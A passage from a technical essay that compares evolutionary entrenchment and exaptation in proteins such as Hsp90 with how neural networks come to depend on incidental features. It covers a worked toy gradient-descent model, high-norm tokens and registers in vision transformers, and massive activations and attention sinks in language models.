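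It is hard to say whether a pairing like this is an exaptation, because the answer depends on what the paired receptor is compared with, as it does under Reeve and Sherman's definition of adaptation. The paired receptor does better than the same receptor with its oily patch exposed, but no better than an ancestor whose patch had not yet become oily. Gould and Vrba required an exaptation to be useful, and the pairing isn't useful when compared with the ancestor. Removing a feature can do harm even if the feature never made anything better.

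### How often changes become entrenched

Researchers may have picked unusual cases in the ring and the receptors. Starr, Flynn and colleagues (2018), in *Pervasive contingency and entrenchment in a billion years of Hsp90 evolution*, avoided this problem by testing every change they could identify in one part of Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold and that yeast cannot live without. Using sequences from 261 species, they traced this part, which is 221 amino acids long, from an ancestor about a billion years old to modern yeast. Changes had occurred at 72 positions, some of them more than once, and yeast had lost 98 ancestral amino acids.

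The team put each of the 98 back into the modern protein, one at a time. They grew the altered yeast in competition with normal yeast and measured the selection coefficient s, the rate at which the logarithm of the ratio between them changed:

s = d/dt [ln(altered cells / normal cells)]

Time is measured in generations, so an s of −0.01 means the altered cells decline by about 1% relative to the normal cells each generation.

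An estimated 93% of the reversions were harmful, though other statistical methods gave figures between 54% and 95%. The median selection coefficient was −0.010. The team had reduced production of Hsp90 to about 1% of normal to make small effects visible, and they estimated that in an ordinary cell the same change would reduce fitness by only about 0.000005 per generation. They think selection would still remove such a change from a large population of microbes.

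This does not yet demonstrate entrenchment, because the modern amino acids might simply be better than the old ones. If so, a protein section with all the old amino acids together should perform very badly. The team tested two such sections in modern yeast, on a scale where 1 is the fitness of normal yeast:

| Age of the reconstructed section | Differences from modern yeast | Fitness expected if the differences acted independently | Fitness measured |
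|---|---|---|---|
| About 450 million years | 42 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| About 1 billion years | 60 | 0.23 | 0.43 |

The older section still had rather low fitness, but this rose to 0.96 when the team also restored one ancestral amino acid elsewhere in Hsp90. The old amino acids work well together, and most of the harm comes from combining them with modern ones.

In one case, a change at position 378 of a protein entrenched a change at position 23. Restoring the old amino acid at position 23 did serious harm, but much less if the team also restored the old one at position 378. The two amino acids touch in the folded protein and help to hold a third in place.

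Starr and colleagues also ran the experiment forwards, putting modern amino acids into the oldest ancestor, and estimated that 53% of them were harmful there. The uncertainty is large, from 27% to 96%, but it seems that many changes became possible only after others had occurred. The researchers call this a daisy chain. One change makes a second possible, and the second may then permit a third. Once the second has occurred, reversing the first becomes harmful. Some reversals did happen, however, as 12 positions changed and later changed back during this history.

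The experiment shows that entrenchment is common in this protein, but not that the entrenched changes began without a benefit. Both adaptations and incidental features can become entrenched, and about 15% of the modern amino acids improved the ancestor in the same test, again with wide uncertainty.

### A constant channel under gradient descent

In proteins, dependence builds up through random mutations that selection fails to remove. Gradient descent adjusts weights to lower the loss, so dependence has to develop differently in a network. A model small enough to solve by hand shows one way this can happen.

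The task is to take a number x, whose average over the training data is zero, and return x + 2. The model's output is

ŷ = x + vc + b

Here c is a channel that holds the value 10 on every input, for reasons that have nothing to do with the task. Some activations in real language models come close to this. The weight v sets how strongly the output depends on the channel, and b is a bias, an adjustable constant. Training can change v and b but not c. Both v and b start at 0, so at first the channel has no effect on the output.

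The x in the output cancels the x in the target, which leaves the same error on every input:

e = vc + b − 2

With the squared error e² as the loss, the two slopes are

∂L/∂v = 2ce and ∂L/∂b = 2e

The slope for v is c, or 10, times the slope for b, so v moves ten times as far at every step. The output then multiplies v by c, so the channel's contribution grows c², or 100, times as fast as the bias. With a learning rate of 0.001, the first step takes v to 0.04 and b to 0.004, so the channel contributes 0.4 of the required 2 and the bias contributes 0.004.

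Since both weights start at zero and keep this ratio, v always equals cb. Training with small steps ends when vc + b = 2, which gives

b = 2/(c² + 1) = 2/101 ≈ 0.02

vc = 2c²/(c² + 1) = 200/101 ≈ 1.98

After training, the channel supplies 100/101 of the offset. The task did not require this, since the model would have fitted the data equally well with v at 0 and b at 2, or with v at 0.2 and b at 0. Gradient descent finds the solution nearest to its starting point, and because the channel is large, that solution relies on it almost entirely. With c at 1, the channel would supply half of the offset, and with c at 0.1, about 1%.

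The channel now looks essential or superfluous depending on how an experimenter removes it. Setting it to zero leaves the output short by 1.98 and raises the squared error from 0 to about 3.92. Replacing it with its mean has no effect, because the mean is 10, the value it already has. Retraining the model without the channel brings the error back to zero because b rises to 2, so the channel is completely replaceable even though the trained model depends heavily on it.

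The channel makes learning faster at a given learning rate. At 0.001, the error halves about every 3 steps with the channel and every 346 steps without it, so an experimenter who stops the second run too soon would conclude that the model needs the channel. Raising the learning rate for the model without the channel removes most of this advantage. That model remains stable at much higher rates, while the one with the channel becomes unstable above about 0.01.

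Unlike the pairing of receptors, the channel is useful from the first step, because v grows only because it lowers the loss. This is co-option, and the channel is an exaptation for supplying the offset, while v is an adaptation. But, as in the protein cases, the finished model relies on something it could have done without, because the weight that would have replaced it never developed.

### Letting training change the channel

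The channel in this model could not change, which makes it a poor test of whether use reshapes a feature. Suppose now that c is a weight too, still starting at 10. One would expect gradient descent to begin reshaping it as soon as it affects the loss. The slope for c is 2ve, however, and v is small throughout training. In the limit of very small steps, the weights change over training time t at the rates

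dv/dt = −2ce and dc/dt = −2ve

It follows that

d(c² − v²)/dt = 2c(−2ve) − 2v(−2ce) = 0

c² − v² therefore stays at its starting value of 100. By the end, v has reached about 0.198, so c is √(100 + 0.198²), or about 10.002. The model relies on the channel for nearly all of the offset, but the channel has changed by only 0.02%.

By contrast, a channel that starts at 0.1 more than triples, to about 0.34, but supplies only about 0.11 of the required 2, and the bias supplies the rest. How much a structure changes during training is therefore a poor guide to how much the network depends on it. A large incidental feature may need hardly any alteration to become useful, in which case comparing the channel before and after training would show almost no difference.

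Without weight decay, c would also stay at 10 if nothing read it, so its persistence would not be evidence of use. With weight decay, an unread channel shrinks towards zero because no gradient opposes the decay. If v reads the channel, shrinking c makes the output too low, and gradient descent raises v and, more weakly, c. The difference c² − v² now shrinks to zero instead of staying constant, so c falls and v rises until they are equal.

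Where they settle depends on what else can supply the offset. With the decay constant λ at 0.1, the model eventually reaches these values:

| Version of the model | c | vc | b | Rise in squared error if c becomes zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing reads the channel | 0 | 0 | 1.90 | 0 |
| Decay on v, c and b | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Decay on v and c only | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| No bias in the model | 1.40 | 1.95 | none | 4.00 |

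Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights. If it applies to all three weights, the penalty is smallest when the channel and the bias split the offset. Each then contributes about 1, and the squares add up to about 3, whereas using either one alone would bring the sum to about 4. Engineers often exempt the bias from weight decay. It can then supply the whole offset without adding to the penalty, and the channel eventually disappears even though the model relied on it for much of training. If there is no bias, the channel has to stay.

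With decay, the channel persists only if losing it would raise the loss enough, even after the other weights adjust. But it takes many steps to see whether a channel will persist. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and the same λ, an unread channel needs about 230,000 steps to shrink from 10 to 1. A channel that the model relies on shrinks almost as fast at first, because v can grow to compensate, and the gradient slows the shrinkage by less than a tenth until c is down to about 3. The model may therefore rely heavily on a feature that shrinks early in training.

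### Beyond the toy model

The example assumes that the channel exists and does not explain where such structure comes from. It also includes a perfect substitute, the bias, which guarantees that retraining will succeed. A real network may have no other component that can do the same work, or may relearn a similar feature when researchers retrain it. Finally, the channel has the same value on every input, while most structure in a network varies with the input, so even replacing that structure with its mean would remove the variation.

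The exact shares also depend on using plain gradient descent. Many optimisers rescale each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. In this model the slope for v is always c times the slope for b. Full rescaling cancels this factor, so both weights move by the same amount and end at 2/11. The model still relies on the channel for the same reason, but a little less. The channel supplies 10/11 of the offset instead of 100/101, and zeroing it raises the squared error to about 3.3.

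The model has only one weight that reads the channel. In a transformer, many later layers may read the same feature, and the layers after them adjust to their outputs. This could produce something like the daisy chain in Hsp90, where undoing one change requires undoing several others. It would also make the feature harder to phase out gradually, since a change that suits one layer may harm another.

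Finally, the toy model has no normalisation. Normalisation can make a feature hard to remove even when the next layer ignores it. In the earlier example, an outlier of 100 in one of four channels made RMSNorm shrink the other three from 1 to about 0.02. The next layer can compensate by ignoring the outlier and learning weights 50 times as large for the other three channels, so that it computes the same thing as if the outlier had never existed. But if an experimenter then sets the outlier to zero, RMSNorm no longer shrinks the other channels. They come out at about 1.15, and the enlarged weights scale them to about 58 instead of 1.

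This case resembles the hydrophobic ratchet more than the constant channel does. The network gets no benefit from the outlier, and removing it does harm only because the weights have adjusted to its presence. Zeroing the outlier would cause a large error in either case. An experimenter could tell the two apart by zeroing the outlier while keeping the RMSNorm divisor at its old value. The error would disappear if the network had only compensated for the outlier, and remain if a later layer used it.

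## High-norm tokens in vision transformers

Most vision transformers have a token for each patch of an image, plus a class token, which belongs to no patch and ends up holding a summary of the whole image. Partway through several widely used models, a few patch tokens unexpectedly lose much of the detail of their own patch. Their vectors become very long, and the class token attends to them strongly.

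The first systematic account of these tokens came from Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, who were looking into a disappointing result. DINO and its successor DINOv2 are image models trained without labels. LOST, an algorithm that locates objects in unlabelled images, had worked very well with features from DINO. DINOv2 had strong results on other tasks, but with LOST it did no better than models trained on labelled images. Its attention maps turned out to contain isolated bright spots in empty parts of the picture, and the spots were tokens with unusually large norms. (The norm of a vector is its length, √(x₁² + … + xₙ²).)

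In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had norms below 100 at the output, but 2.37% had norms above 150. These outliers' norms were roughly ten times as large as those of the other tokens, and the distribution of norms had two separate peaks. The two groups diverged around layer 15 of 40. Outliers appeared only after about a third of training, and only in the three largest of the six DINOv2 sizes. They tended to fall on patches that looked almost the same as their four neighbours, often in a plain background, where discarding one patch's content loses little information.

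Darcet and colleagues then used linear probes to find out what the tokens contained. A linear probe is a simple predictor trained on a network's vectors without changing the network.

| What the probe predicts | From a normal patch token | From a high-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Pixels of the patch (error, lower is better) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| Type of aircraft in the image (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% |
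| Type of car in the image (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet class of the image (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% |

The high-norm tokens held less information about their own patch and more about the whole image than other tokens did. Their advantage in whole-image information was very large for aircraft and cars but quite small for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Darcet and colleagues proposed that large, well-trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store, process and retrieve global information.

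In Gould and Vrba's terms, this would be co-option of the token. The designers gave every patch a token, and training later puts some of those tokens to a different use. This leaves open whether the high norm is also a by-product that the network came to use, or something that training built for the new role.

### Supplying spare tokens

If a network uses redundant patches as working space, extra tokens should free those patches. Darcet and colleagues added tokens with learned starting values and no image content, which they called registers, and discarded them at the output. Researchers in machine translation had tried similar memory tokens in 2020. Darcet and colleagues trained three kinds of model with and without registers: DeiT-III, which learns from labels, OpenCLIP, which learns from captions, and DINOv2. With registers, the high-norm patches disappeared from all three. One register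 was enough to remove the visible spots from DINOv2, but they settled on four, which add less than 2% to the computation.

The next table gives each score without registers and then with them. Higher scores are better. The segmentation task is to predict the type of object at every pixel, and the last column is the percentage of images in which LOST located an object correctly.

| Model | ImageNet classification | ADE20k segmentation | Object discovery (VOC 2007) |
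|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7 → 84.7 | 38.9 → 39.1 | 11.7 → 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 → 78.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 38.8 → 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3 → 84.8 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 35.3 → 55.4 |

Registers hardly affected classification but greatly improved object discovery in two of the models, though DINOv2 still fell short of the original DINO's score of 61.9. LOST, the object discovery method, compares patches with one another, so a few tokens that no longer describe their patches can easily distort its results.

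OpenCLIP did slightly worse with registers, and the reason may help explain what its outliers do. For this model, Darcet and colleagues ran LOST on the value vectors from attention. The outliers were plainly visible in the vectors that determine attention scores, but not in the values. The researchers suggested that the matrix that computes the values maps the outlying part of these tokens to zero, but they did not pursue this further. If so, a head that attends to such a token would draw little from whatever makes it an outlier. This would give a head with nothing relevant to attend to somewhere to put the attention that softmax forces it to assign. However, the observation about the values is based on looking at a few maps.

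In a DINOv2 model retrained with registers, no patch token was an outlier any more, but the registers themselves had large norms, so the experiment doesn't prove that networks can do without high-norm tokens. A probe for aircraft type scored 73.3% when trained on a high-norm patch from a model without registers, and 71.1% when trained on the register of a model with one. Ordinary patches held about as much information about aircraft type as before, with probe scores of 15.5% and 14.5%.

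The experiment therefore differs from retraining without a component. It shows that whatever the high-norm tokens do can be done outside the patches. Showing that the function itself is replaceable would require a model that performs just as well with neither outliers nor registers.

Registers have since become a routine part of new designs. *ViT-5* (2026) includes four by default. *VGGT-Ω* (2026), which processes several images together, uses registers to pass information between the images and then keeps them for later tasks, whereas earlier models usually discarded them. Larson and colleagues reserved "exaptation" for new uses that somebody chose, so by their definition this second use is an exaptation even if the first was not.

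### Moving the outliers

Each transformer layer contains attention heads and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes every token separately. The MLP's units, called neurons, each have an activation for every token. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the outliers to a handful of these neurons.

They worked mainly on a version of OpenCLIP in which outliers appear just after the MLP of layer 6. Their search had three steps:

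1. Run many images through the model and mark every token whose norm exceeds a threshold, 75 for this model.
2. For each neuron in the layers before the outliers appear, average its activation over the marked tokens.
3. Keep the ten neurons with the highest averages.

They called the neurons they found register neurons. With a threshold of 150, the same procedure identified 45 in DINOv2-L, a smaller version of the model that Darcet and colleagues had mostly studied.

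To move an outlier, the team took each register neuron's highest activation anywhere in the image, copied it to a chosen token and set that neuron to zero for every other token. The chosen token became the outlier and drew the attention. The team could also arrange outliers in the shape of a heart. Giving randomly chosen neurons the same high activations did not have this effect, so the effect depends on what the register neurons write into the residual stream.

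Moving the outliers also provides causal evidence that an outlier loses information about its own patch. CLIP models are easily misled by writing in a picture, and may label an object according to a word written on it. In a set of such images, the text misled the model 50.5% of the time. When Jiang and colleagues moved the outliers onto the patches that contained the text, the rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they blanked out the text in the image.

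Next they appended a token made of zeros and moved the outliers there. The model had not been trained with such a token. The patch norms returned to normal, and the new token did most of what a trained register does. In DINOv2-L, it raised object discovery on VOC 2007 from 32.2 to 53.8, compared with 56.2 for a version trained with registers. Much of the benefit of registers therefore comes from removing the outliers from the patches, which doesn't require retraining.

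Simply deleting the outliers was another matter. These are the results for OpenCLIP on ImageNet, where the model had to classify images without any training on that task:

| Intervention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 71.3% |
| Move the register neurons' activity to an extra token | 71.3% |
| Set the register neurons to zero | 55.6% |
| Set them to zero and add a constant to attention | 71.3% |

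Zeroing ten neurons lowers accuracy by 15.7 percentage points, or about 22% of its original value. This model relies on the outliers, but it doesn't matter which token holds them.

The last row comes from an appendix, where Jiang and colleagues call the method preliminary, but it is the most informative of the four. For each attention head, they averaged the key and the value of the extra token over 1,000 images. (A key is the vector that a head compares with the current token's query to get an attention score.) They then removed the extra token, zeroed the register neurons and built the averages, k′ and v′, into the head. For a token with query q, the head's output becomes

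(exp(s′) · v′ + exp(s₁) · v₁ + … + exp(sₘ) · vₘ) / (exp(s′) + exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₘ))

where s′ = q · k′ / √d and d is the length of the query. The head behaves as if one more token were present, although none is. High norms disappeared from every layer and accuracy went back to where it had been.

Because k′ and v′ are the same for every image, v′ carries no information about the current image. Its attention weight can vary because it depends on q, but the head always receives a multiple of the same vector. As with the toy model's constant channel, zeroing the feature does a lot of harm, but replacing it with its average does none.

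The recovery also shows by what route the harm spread. The added term acts only through attention, so that must be where the other tokens missed the outliers. Normalisation is an unlikely culprit, because LayerNorm rescales each token on its own, and an extreme value in one token doesn't shrink the channels of another. The experiment leaves open which part of the term matters. It adds v′ to the output, and it also enlarges the denominator, which takes weight away from all the real tokens. Either could be what the later layers had adjusted to. (Massive activations in language models seem to act as constants of a similar kind.)

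### Stored information and used information

The result with the constant fits awkwardly with the idea that high-norm tokens are a memory for global information. Probes do show that these tokens contain such information. In DINOv2-L, Jiang and colleagues got 84.5% on ImageNet from an outlier token and 73.3% from a patch in the centre of the image. But a probe is trained separately and can pick up information that no later layer uses. A token that has lost its patch content and collects information from all over the image might well predict the image's class whether or not anything in the network depends on it.

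Several later papers are relevant, and most of them also add a new component that reads the tokens. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to three CLIP models. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Some of the features responded almost exclusively to outliers. In the smallest model, their average activation was 83.45 on outliers and 1.66 on other tokens.

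Subtracting this group of features from the final vectors improved a linear probe's accuracy at classifying images in all three models, from 74.82% to 75.54% in the smallest, so the probe did not need them. In one of the larger models, removing all the other features instead helped even more, raising accuracy from 80.69% to 82.89%, which means the outlier features must have held plenty of information about the class. Because Ro and colleagues removed the outlier features only after the last layer, the experiment can't show whether earlier layers used them.

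Results for registers are similar. *Leveraging Registers in Vision Transformers for Robust Adaptation* (2025) combined DINOv2's class token with the average of its registers. Accuracy stayed about the same on ordinary test images but rose on images unlike the training data, by roughly 1.5% to 2.7% on three benchmarks for the largest model. For *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (October 2026), Drexlin, Hense and Dippel trained decoders to rebuild images from the frozen outputs of DINOv2 and DINOv3. Giving the decoders registers as well as patches improved the rebuilt images, particularly their overall colour. When the team replaced an image's registers with those from a recoloured copy and kept the original patches, the rebuilt image shifted towards the new colours.

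Registers therefore vary with the image, and a decoder trained to read them can use that variation. DINOv2 itself may or may not use it. Of these experiments, only the one with the constant changes what the network's own layers receive, and it covers one model and one task. It shows that OpenCLIP can classify ImageNet photographs without any image-specific content in its outliers. Other models could rely on that content more. When Jiang and colleagues merged the four trained registers of DINOv2-L into one artificial token, the merged token's contribution to the other tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.834 with the original. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) Because the match is imperfect, trained registers may do more than hold large values.

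### Which claims hold in other models

Darcet and colleagues did most of their analysis on the largest DINOv2. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) tested each of the original claims on more models, including smaller ones and two hierarchical designs, Swin and PVT, which process an image in stages at decreasing resolution.

The original paper treated bright spots in attention maps and high-norm tokens as the same thing. Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed this for the largest DINOv2, but in DINOv2-L they found tokens that drew a lot of attention without having an unusual norm at the output. This discrepancy may partly depend on the layer where norms are measured. Jiang and colleagues noticed that the largest norms in DINOv2-L drop in the final layer, so they identified outliers one layer earlier. A token could therefore have a high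 norm when it enters the last attention layer and a fairly ordinary one at the output.

Outliers appear in large models, but also in small versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, and OpenCLIP-B has higher norms than the much larger OpenCLIP-H. This corrects the rule that Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute to Darcet and colleagues' original paper, that outliers come from training models with more than 300 million parameters. It is consistent with the original observations, because Darcet and colleagues had mentioned outliers in both families at size B and found the size threshold only in DINOv2. Neither study found outliers in the small and base versions of DINOv2.

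The link with redundant patches held up in the largest DINOv2, OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M. It was weak in Swin and absent in PVT.

To test the claim about local and global information, the team repeated the probes, counting the top 2% of tokens by norm as outliers in every model. The table therefore includes "outliers" even for DINOv2-S, although none of its tokens has an unusually high norm.

| Model | Patch position, normal token | Patch position, high-norm token | Image class, normal token | Image class, high-norm token |
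|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G (the largest) | 45.5% | 7.6% | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8% | 8.2% | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| DeiT3-M | 7.5% | 7.1% | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| DINOv2-S | 28.1% | 19.2% | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| Swin-S | 19.4% | 13.4% | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| PVT-b2 | 37.8% | 100.0% | 69.3% | 63.5% |

High-norm tokens are clearly better for classifying the image in the first three models, the ones with conspicuous outliers and a conventional design. The loss of position information is clear only in DINOv2-G. In OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M, hardly any token's position can be recovered by the end, so there is little to lose, but high-norm tokens in those two models were much worse for reconstructing the pixels of their patch.

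PVT reverses both results. Baxevanakis and colleagues suggest that its high-norm tokens preserve coarse spatial structure as the resolution falls. A score of exactly 100% is suspicious, though. PVT's final grid has only 49 positions, and if the high-norm tokens nearly always occur in the same one or two, a classifier could predict the position without learning much from the token.

The team confirmed that registers clean up the attention maps of DINOv2 and slightly improve classification accuracy at all four sizes. The smallest model went from 81.15% to 81.65% and the largest from 86.90% to 87.29%. The smallest model improved even though it had no high-norm patches for the registers to remove, so either registers help in some other way or the difference is chance variation between separately trained models. Adding the registers to the input of the final classifier gave no consistent improvement,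 which suggests that for ordinary classification they mostly duplicate information already in the class token and the patches.

### Ablating outliers in a small model

A more recent study, *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026), seems to show that networks barely use high-norm patches. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on high-norm patches from a standard DINOv2 and on register tokens from a version with registers. For each image, they set the five most active features to zero, rebuilt the vectors from the remaining features and let the network continue. They then measured how much the cosine similarity between the patch vectors with and without the intervention fell. It fell by 0.31% when they ablated the features of high-norm patches and by 48.17% when they ablated register features. Varma and colleagues concluded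 that register features matter about 150 times as much for the stability of the network's representations.

Varma and colleagues' choice of model is a problem. They worked on layer 8 of DINOv2-small, a size at which the original study saw no outliers and Baxevanakis and colleagues later found none either. They defined outliers as the top 2.37% of tokens by norm, a percentage taken from the largest DINOv2. A fixed percentage always selects some tokens, even when none has an unusually high norm. Unless layer 8 contains real outliers that fade before the output, the figure of 0.31% describes tokens whose norms are slightly above average. It is weak evidence about the tokens that Darcet and colleagues discovered, or about the ones whose removal lowered OpenCLIP's performance by 15.7 points.

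The figure for registers is also hard to interpret. Ablating the five *least* active register features did almost as much damage, 47.05%, so it can't matter much which features are ablated. Varma and colleagues infer that any large enough disturbance overwhelms the registers. Alternatively, some of the damage may come from the autoencoder. Every ablation replaced the real register tokens with the autoencoder's reconstructions, which had a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 with the originals.

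They also ran a simpler test, replacing whole registers with an average, one after another. Replacing one of the four lowered cosine similarity by only about 0.01, but replacing a second brought the total drop to about 0.50. This small network relies heavily on its registers, even though small DINOv2 models trained without registers don't develop conspicuous high-norm patches. Supplying a spare token can apparently make a network depend on it, much as yeast came to need the third protein in its proton pump.

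The test's result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that a constant can replace the outliers in OpenCLIP, because an average should be a good substitute for a token that works as a constant. The two experiments used different models, replaced different things and measured the harm differently, and any of these differences could explain the discrepancy.

### Where the outliers come from

Darcet and colleagues could not fully determine which aspects of training produce outliers, and Baxevanakis and colleagues still called the cause an open question in 2026. Training without labels is not the deciding factor, because DINO and DINOv2 are both trained that way and only DINOv2 has outliers. Masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image, also have none. Darcet and colleagues attributed this to the autoencoders' training objective, which scores each patch separately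 and does not require a summary of the whole image.

In the original DINOv2, outliers were more common at some positions in the image than at others, in a pattern of vertical stripes. During training, the software sometimes shrank a 16 × 16 grid of position markers to 7 × 7, using an interpolation method that skipped a standard smoothing step. As a result, some positions received stronger gradients than others, in a similar striped pattern. When the team restored the smoothing, the stripes disappeared but the outliers remained, mostly near the edges of the image. The stripes were incidental, since nothing about photographs or the task called for them, and the skipped smoothing step explains only where outliers tended to appear.

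The exact location of an outlier seems fairly arbitrary. Ro and colleagues cropped the same image twice, with the second crop shifted by one patch, and compared the patches that appeared in both. The pixels in these patches were identical, but the outliers often appeared in different patches. In the smallest CLIP model, the distribution of attention to outliers shifted by an average of 5.4 patch widths between crops, compared with 2.5 for attention to other patches. Whether a patch becomes an outlier therefore depends on the rest of the image as well as on the patch itself.

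Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, offer a rival explanation, in which the high norms are a late symptom of a problem that starts much earlier. In a standard vision transformer, the patch most similar to the class token lay inside the box around the main object for only 42.7% of images, compared with 68.4% for a ResNet, an older convolutional design. The share hardly changed during training. The training label applies to the whole image, attention can carry information anywhere, and most patches are background, so the easiest way to lower the loss is to spread information about the object into the background, which Shi and colleagues call lazy aggregation.

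Registers removed the high norms but did not help with this problem, and the score fell slightly, to 41.5%. In a smaller model, restricting attention to small windows in every layer raised the score from 50.1% to 59.8% but lowered classification accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%. Shi and colleagues report that a new way of forming the class token, which favours patches likely to show the object, also removes the high norms.

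This is decent evidence that something goes wrong with background patches long before any norms become extreme, but it doesn't explain the norms. The original DINO scores only 45.3% on the same test and has no high-norm tokens, so lazy aggregation can occur without them. Something else must turn a background patch that carries global information into a vector ten times as long as its neighbours.

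The high norm is an exaptation only if it appeared before it became useful. On Shi and colleagues' account, gradient descent put global information into background tokens because this lowered the loss. That would make the arrangement an adaptation, and the high norm could be a side effect of it. If the attention heads instead needed a constant default, gradient descent may have produced the high norm because it supplied one, and the norm would itself be an adaptation. Darcet and colleagues tracked the norms through training but did not test how much removing the outliers would hurt performance at each stage, so their curves cannot show whether the high norm appeared before it became useful.

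## Massive activations and attention sinks in language models

In many language models, a few activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) are thousands of times larger than the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* and studied them closely in LLaMA2-7B, Meta's open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. On a short text, at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations in a middle layer were massive. The largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2.

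These spikes, as later papers call them, occur in very few places. In LLaMA2-7B they affect two of the 4,096 channels, and only on the first token of the text and the first full stop or line break. In some other models they occur only on the first token, and in others they also occur on words that carry little meaning, such as "and" or "of". The spikes in LLaMA2-7B appear abruptly in the second of its 32 layers, stay almost constant through the middle layers and shrink near the end.

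Tokens with massive activations are usually also attention sinks, meaning they receive a large share of attention whatever their content, much like high-norm patches in vision transformers. These activations are exaptations if they would exist anyway and attention heads came to use them, but not if training produces them because they create sinks.

### Zeros and averages

Mingjie Sun and colleagues overwrote the massive activations in the layer where they first appear, then ran the remaining layers. The table gives perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, where lower is better) and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

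| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity on WikiText | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to their mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the massive activations, at most four numbers, reduced the smaller model to roughly the level of guessing, while zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. Replacing the massive activations with their mean made almost no difference. In LLaMA2-7B the largest one averaged 2,557 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of only 141, so the later layers receive nearly the same value every time. The model relies on these spikes, as the toy model relies on its constant channel, but it doesn't need their small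 variation.

Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, found a similar dependence in hybrid models, a newer kind that uses ordinary softmax attention in only some layers and linear attention in the rest. Linear attention keeps a running state of fixed size and takes less computation on long texts. In six hybrid models, deleting the four largest values at the input to every softmax layer cut average accuracy on eleven benchmarks by between 21.9% and 63.6% of its original level.

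Mingjie Sun and colleagues also trained models to test whether they could work without massive activations. They gave every attention head in GPT-2, a small language model, an extra key k′ and value v′. The head's output then has the same form as in the experiment that replaced OpenCLIP's outliers with a constant, except that the model learns k′ and v′ during training. This model performed as well as an ordinary GPT-2 and developed no massive activations. A third model, with an extra token at the start of every text, did equally well but still developed them. The extra token only gave massive activations a place to form, as registers did in DINOv2, whereas the learned key and value made them unnecessary. The researchers cautioned that they had the resources to test this only in a small model.

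They ran a related test on DINOv2 models with registers, replacing every register in every layer with its average over 10,000 images. ImageNet accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in all four model sizes. These models can evidently classify images without image-specific information in their registers, although other tasks might still need it.

### From a spike to a sink

The ablations don't explain where the spikes come from or how they attract attention. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced both in the Llama and Qwen families of models. The spike begins in an early MLP, which papers on language models usually call a feed-forward block. In these models the block computes

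F(h) = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h)

where h is the token's vector after RMSNorm, the three Ws are weight matrices and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU(x) = x / (1 + exp(−x)) is close to x when x is large and positive, and close to zero when x is large and negative.

For the tokens that develop spikes in LLaMA2-7B, SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged. If we ignore it, each entry of the product is one linear function of h times another, and each output channel k is a weighted sum of such products. We can therefore write the output as

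y_k ≈ hᵀ S_k h

where S_k is a symmetric matrix built from the weights. In the spike channels, S_k has one eigenvalue λ that is far larger than the others. Let s be the corresponding eigenvector, scaled to length 1. Then

y_k ≈ λ (s · h)²

RMSNorm gives h a length of √d, where d is the number of channels, provided that its learned multipliers are folded into the weights that follow. If θ is the angle between h and s, then s · h = √d · cos θ, and so

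y_k ≈ λ · d · cos²θ

(The paper prints λ · √d · cos θ, apparently because the square was lost.)

For a vector pointing in a random direction, cos²θ averages 1/d, so the output averages λ. A vector pointing exactly along s gives an output of dλ, which is 4,096λ in LLaMA2-7B, and even a vector 60 degrees from s gives 1,024λ. Only a few tokens have vectors that point close to s, and they get very large values. All the spike channels have nearly the same s, so they spike on the same tokens, and the ratios between their values depend on their eigenvalues and hardly at all on the token.

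The first token's vector points towards s because of the token's position. Tokens can attend only to themselves and to earlier tokens, so the first token gives all its attention to itself. The attention part of each early layer therefore applies the same linear map to any token that comes first, which turns its vector towards s. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that, in each of seven models, at least 98.4% of the vocabulary tokens they put in first position developed spikes. Full stops and line breaks attend mainly to themselves in the early layers, so attention transforms their vectors in a similar way.

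The spike then stays in the residual stream because the values that the middle layers add to those channels are typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller. Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks cancel the spike by writing values of the same size and opposite sign. This output would be useless in a network without spikes, so part of the late blocks must have adjusted to the spikes.

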